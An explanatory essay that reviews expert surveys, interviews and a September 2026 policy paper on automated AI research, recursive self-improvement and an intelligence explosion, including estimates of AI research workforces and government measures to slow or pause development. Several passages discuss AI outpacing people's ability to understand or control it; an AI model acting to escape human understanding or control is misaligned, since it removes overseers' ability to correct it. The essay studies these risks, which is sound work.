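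The wording of a question can change AI researchers' forecasts more than years of news about AI. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues answered at least one question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a response rate of 15 per cent. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

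*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the next survey round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The dates had moved to 2042 and 2098, so the gap was still 56 years. The analysis covered 1,580 people and probably included too few from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found participants.

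A panel using a different definition gave later dates than the 2042 forecast for tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters expected AI to succeed by 2028 at 80 per cent of software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The experts expected this by 2030.

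### Forecasts of compounding and reach

AI Impacts came closest to asking about compounding by itself. In 2023 it presented 299 researchers with the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Of the researchers, 29 per cent thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely. The question assumes automation, so it mainly tests belief in compounding, although a single large boost from automation would also make the argument correct.

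In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 54 per cent of respondents gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at least about an even chance of being right. A year later the figure was 53 per cent, although the forecast date for machines that beat people at every task was now 13 years earlier. Researchers apparently came to expect human-level AI sooner without changing their minds about an explosion.

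To gauge views on reach, AI Impacts asked 282 other participants to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median participant gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better at all professions within two years, and 60 per cent within thirty. These answers are closer to Chalmers's timescale of decades than to a takeoff in days. But a machine could count as vastly better just because it was vastly cheaper, so the figures may overstate belief in superintelligence.

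In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster said 8 per cent.

METR then asked what they would think if AI beat people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, but the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. The expert forecasters thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. These answers roughly estimate how likely progress is to compound once AI research is automated. But effective compute includes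 purchased chips, and two fast years don't show that progress can sustain itself. With so few forecasters, one changed answer can also shift a median.

Interviews give a better idea of why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Yet in 16 interviews, researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth. They mentioned computing power most often as a constraint, in 11 interviews, and data in five.

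A researcher can worry about automation and doubt compounding without contradiction, because even a one-off boost could leave governments too little time to react. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writes that researchers at the top companies worry about automating their own job more than any other.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One company researcher said colleagues had seen earlier objections to AI proved wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said anyone who raised the subject risked looking like a crackpot. Interviewees also noted that believers tend to join AI companies and that those companies gain from impressing investors. The split therefore doesn't show which side is right. The counts are also rough, because one author alone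 grouped the remarks into themes and Claude sorted the interviewees' positions.

Answers to questions about an "intelligence explosion" are hard to compare because the definitions differ. Field and colleagues described exponential growth that eventually no longer needs people, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for abilities that become infinite in a finite time. Someone could consistently expect the first and rule out the second.

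Multiplying average answers from these surveys would also give a misleading probability for the whole chain. If half of the respondents give two steps a chance of 0.9 each and the other half give them 0.1 each, both averages are 0.5, and their product is 0.25. Multiplying each respondent's two answers first and then averaging the results gives 0.41. The survey questions also went to different people and used different assumptions.

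### The September 2026 paper

Chan and 21 co-authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that governments should urgently prepare for an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They say existing evidence suggests this is possible but don't give a probability.

In their argument, better AI enlarges the AI research workforce, which then produces better AI. They estimate the size of that workforce from the amount of text AI can produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. On a set of research tasks, AI agents produced about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level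 AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If it had to think for much longer, the workforce would be smaller.

They base the speed of the loop on 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found returns to research of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. At those returns, each doubling of software quality would take, on average, 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress after about 17 months would be ten times as fast as it is today.

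This calculation is less certain than it sounds. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent intervals extend below the threshold of 1. The averages also imply that doubling the research workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising if researchers duplicate one another's work. Correcting this alone, with the return to research unchanged, delays the tenfold speedup to about 23 months, but the size of the return matters much more.

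Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the true return may be lower, because past gains came while companies were rapidly adding chips. It may also be higher, since most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training. They leave open whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs, a requirement that could rule out an explosion through software alone. They also leave open how far AI could get before physical limits slowed it. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the authors consider such an explosion far from certain.

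They ask governments to do three things:

- **Obtain information.** Companies might have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers.
- **Develop ways to slow or steer the process.** These include safety conditions for continued development, plans for pausing particular work in data centres, and tools for verifying international agreements.
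- **Prepare society.** Governments should write emergency plans, build defences against misuse such as AI-enabled biological attacks, and protect the checks on their own power.

Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. They argue for preparing now because progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. This argument doesn't require an explosion to be likely, so a government that gave the first three steps only a 24 per cent chance, as in the invented example, could still find most of these measures worthwhile.

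### How seldom anyone asks about the last two steps

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. Of 912 researchers, only 20 per cent thought this likely or very likely, and at least 40 per cent thought it unlikely. The published percentages add up to only 80, so some of the figures are incomplete or wrong. The answers are also only weak evidence about whether people could use better tools to understand a superintelligence, because the question was about ordinary systems in 2028 and their explanations of themselves.

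In his newsletter, Clark says we are already in the early stages of the singularity, which he defines as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them. Under this definition, people could understand the advances if they had enough time. His example is an AI system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about quantum computing, on the third day of its run.

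Seventeen of the people interviewed by Field and colleagues raised the worry that AI would outpace our ability to understand or control it. One compared the singularity to an event horizon because he couldn't see what would follow such rapid self-improvement. But the researchers didn't ask everyone how likely incomprehensibility or unpredictability was.

Surveys more often ask whether the future will be good or bad. In 2023, researchers on average gave human-level machines a 23 per cent chance of having an extremely good long-run effect and a 9 per cent chance of having an extremely bad one. These answers don't show whether the respondents trust their own forecasts. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced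 AI. A person could favour that policy while doubting any of the five steps.

METR's pilot offers indirect evidence on unpredictability. Superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median superforecaster gave each event less than a 0.5 per cent chance, and the median expert more than 18 per cent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration of AI didn't close the gap. At least one group must be badly wrong, but this doesn't show that good forecasts are impossible.

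Survey researchers could ask about incomprehensibility and unpredictability more directly. They could ask whether specialists will be able to explain most of AI's major discoveries within a year of publication, and whether today's forecasts for the decade after superintelligence will turn out better than guesses. Until someone asks such questions, the evidence of opinion on these steps comes mostly from individual writers.

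| Step | Who accepts it | Who doubts it | Ground for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Clark thinks it more likely than not by the end of 2028; Chan and colleagues take full automation seriously | Yang, in Der Spiegel; some academics interviewed by Field and colleagues | People still choose what to improve, and AI is poor at judging its own results and finding new directions |
| Compounding | Chalmers and Bostrom; Eth and Davidson think it possible once research is automated | Thorstad and Naam; Cunningham and colleagues doubt that it is happening yet | Ideas get harder to find, and the present loop is too weak |
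| Reach | Good, Chalmers and Bostrom | Thorstad; Ord doubts growth to infinity and superiority at everything | Shortages, physical limits, and a lack of data or quick tests in some fields |
| Incomprehensibility | Vinge and Yampolskiy; Clark, in the sense that people can't keep up | Deutsch | People can understand anything explicable if they have enough time and help |
| Unpredictability | Vinge, in a weakened form; Yampolskiy, for particular decisions | Hanson, Bostrom and Nielsen, for the general course of events | Competition, common subgoals or partial knowledge may still allow useful forecasts |
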